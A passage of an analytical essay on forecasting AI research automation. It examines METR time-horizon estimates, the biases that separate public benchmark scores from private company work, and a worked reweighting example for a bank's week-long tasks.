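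All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

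Lifland and colleagues say their central inference depends on METR being right. They also warn that they worked quickly and may have made modeling errors in getting from METR's estimate to a date, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. Forecasters can't check the estimate itself as they can those modeling steps, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

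The factor of 1.7 depends heavily on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall acceleration is 2 but AI caused only 40% of it, the factor is 1.25, which would be much weaker support for a date in 2027. The factor also depends on the overall acceleration. METR wouldn't be surprised if that were 1.3 or 3, which would change the factor to about 1.2 or 2.1 if AI's share stayed at 80%.

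Other forecasters drew on the same report. Cotra (2026), who hadn't seen the unredacted version, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also moved strongly toward expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately toward expecting progress to then keep accelerating by itself.

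Davidson's main doubt is about computing power. A doubling of speed without faster growth in computing power rules out the strongest claims that experiments limit progress, but they could still limit it later. Davidson counts METR's statement that it saw no foreseeable bottleneck as evidence against a later limit. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that statement too.

These forecasts shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence, because all three are wrong in the same direction if the hidden data has a more ordinary explanation. Forecasters could show this dependence by publishing two dates, one with METR's assessment and one without it.

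### Which way each bias points

The table shows how each problem affects estimates of what AI can do now (the level) and how fast it is improving (the trend). "Too fast" means measured progress is faster than real progress on the work in question.

| Source of bias | Level | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Owners share easy tasks more readily | Too high | Too fast if hard private tasks improve more slowly, otherwise little affected |
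| Automatic grading | Too high | Probably too fast, because developers can train on checkable work |
| Evaluators choose tasks that models fail | Too low | Too fast at first |
| Ceilings | Scores too low, horizons unreliable | Scores too slow, horizons wrong in either direction |
| Unreleased models | Too low | Too slow if delays before release are growing |
| Selective publication | Usually too high | Too fast if companies become choosier |

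The first row applies to time horizons. When forecasters measure progress in percentage points instead, easy shared tasks can exaggerate it in one year and hide it in the next, as in the example of the firm with 100 tasks.

Automatic grading affects which tasks METR can include and what counts as success. METR reports on its page that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of grading it with a program. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, states that its tasks usually need much less context than an average task in the middle of a larger project.

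Developers also train heavily on such work. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time. Most were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning tasks, which developers were already targeting for commercial reasons. One or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably, even if nobody was trying to game the chart.

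Near a benchmark's ceiling, a model's percentage score has little room to rise, but its estimated time horizon becomes unstable. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks and that the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that range represents more than 13 months of progress. Small analytical choices also matter more near a ceiling. When METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, its horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and changed less for earlier ones.

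The effect of unreleased models is easier to estimate. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months and developers finish models three months before releasing them, the best private horizon is about 1.8 times the best public one. A constant delay doesn't change the trend, but if the delay grew by two months over a year, the doubling time measured from public models would be 4.3 months.

For work like the merger model, the biases that make the level too high are probably larger than those that make it too low. A release delay accounts for less than a factor of two, while the measured gaps between benchmarks and work inside AI companies are many times that. The direction of the error in the trend is much less certain.

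### Can public trends predict private performance?

Forecasters can reasonably rely on public benchmarks if public and private scores rise together, even if the scores don't match. METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons across several domains, although the horizons differ widely in length. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

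A few published scores can test the argument on private work. Across the five models in the earlier CursorBench table, CursorBench scores had a correlation of 0.96 with public scores on Terminal-Bench and 0.91 with those on SWE-bench Multilingual. Across the six models listed earlier for SWE-Bench Pro, the correlation between public and commercial scores was 0.98.

But the SWE-Bench Pro figure mostly reflects the difference between old and new models. Among the four newer models, the correlation was only 0.36, though four models are too few for a precise estimate. Two tests will correlate highly if one group of models does much better than the other on both. Public scores may therefore predict that next year's models will do better at a bank's work without predicting which model the bank should choose.

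Correlation also doesn't measure relative speed. If the private horizon doubled once every time the public horizon doubled twice, the logarithms of the two horizons would have a correlation of 1, but the private horizon would take twice as long to double. Forecasters need the slope of the relationship, and nobody has published one for a large set of proprietary tasks.

Forecasts also depend on why benchmark scores rise together, and Epoch AI offers two explanations. Models may have a general ability that improves everything they do, in which case their performance on private tasks should improve along with public scores. Or developers may buy training data in one field after another, in which case scores could rise together without models improving much in fields where firms won't sell their work.

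Some evidence suggests that models have general ability. Epoch AI found that models improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers were unlikely to have trained on. On a benchmark that involves rebuilding large programs, models did nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But these tasks have clear answers, so the results don't show how well models would meet a bank's unwritten standards.

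Agreement between benchmarks can also reflect shared errors. A critic on the website of the AI news outlet Transformer objects that many of the human times in METR's other domains are guesses, that the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and that developers train for all of them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a website's mathematical programming problems and found the results useful for ranking models. But even within mathematics, a model's horizon depended on the task family and on whose times served as the human baseline.

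The most direct evidence against the defense comes from inside AI companies. Naam's extrapolation from the capability index gives the best model on September 1 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The gaps of 33 and 41 times described earlier are fairer comparisons because the models are matched. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did.

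Naam considers the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β = 0.6, that alone would shorten its 80% horizon by a factor of five, but its 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a large part of the gap, but not why it is growing, unless they were becoming more common.

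The evidence supports using public trends to predict the direction of private progress, but not using the public horizon as an estimate of the private one. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish that private progress is slower, though they are a good reason not to assume that it is equally fast.

### A worked correction

Suppose a public test has many tasks that each take a person 40 hours. In 80% of them a program can check the answer, and in 20% success depends on judgment. The best model completes 60% of the checkable tasks and 10% of the judgment tasks, so its score is:

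0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50

Its 50% horizon on this test is therefore 40 hours. Now suppose a bank reports that its own week-long work has the opposite mix, with 20% checkable tasks and 80% that depend on judgment. Reweighting gives:

0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20

The model would complete 20% of the bank's week-long tasks. With β = 0.6, that success rate at 40 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 8 hours, so the bank's horizon is a fifth of the public one. This estimate is approximate because a mixture of two types of task doesn't follow a single curve exactly. It also assumes that the public judgment tasks are as difficult as the bank's. If the bank's are harder, the true gap is larger.

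The forecast then depends on what happens to the gap. If it stays at a factor of five, the bank's horizon has the same doubling time as the public one but starts log₂ 5 = 2.3 doublings behind. The delay is about 8 months, whatever the target. If the gap grows and takes G months to double, the private doubling time becomes longer:

1 / D(private) = 1 / D(public) − 1 / G

The table applies this to a 160-hour target, roughly the time an analyst might spend on a merger model, with a public doubling time of 3.6 months.

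| Assumption about the bank's tasks | Horizon now | Doubling time | Time to reach 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the public test | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| Gap stays at a factor of 5 | 8 hours | 3.6 months | 16 months |
| Gap doubles every year | 8 hours | 5.1 months | 22 months |
| Gap doubles every 6 months | 8 hours | 9.0 months | 39 months |
| Gap halves every year | 8 hours | 2.8 months | 12 months |

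If the gap is fixed, even a very large error in the level changes the forecast date by a limited amount. A factor of 33, the gap in the matched comparison with OpenAI's internal work, would add about 18 months. A growing gap is more serious because the delay increases with the target. If the gap doubled every 3.6 months, as fast as the public horizon, the bank's horizon wouldn't grow.

Reweighting is the more reliable part of the correction, since it needs only task counts from the bank and enough public tasks of each type. Measuring how the gap grows requires repeating private tests over time. After a year, the model in this example would succeed on about 65% of the bank's 40-hour tasks if the gap stayed fixed, and 50% if it doubled. With 50 such tasks, the margin of error would be about 14 points, barely small enough to tell the two cases apart.
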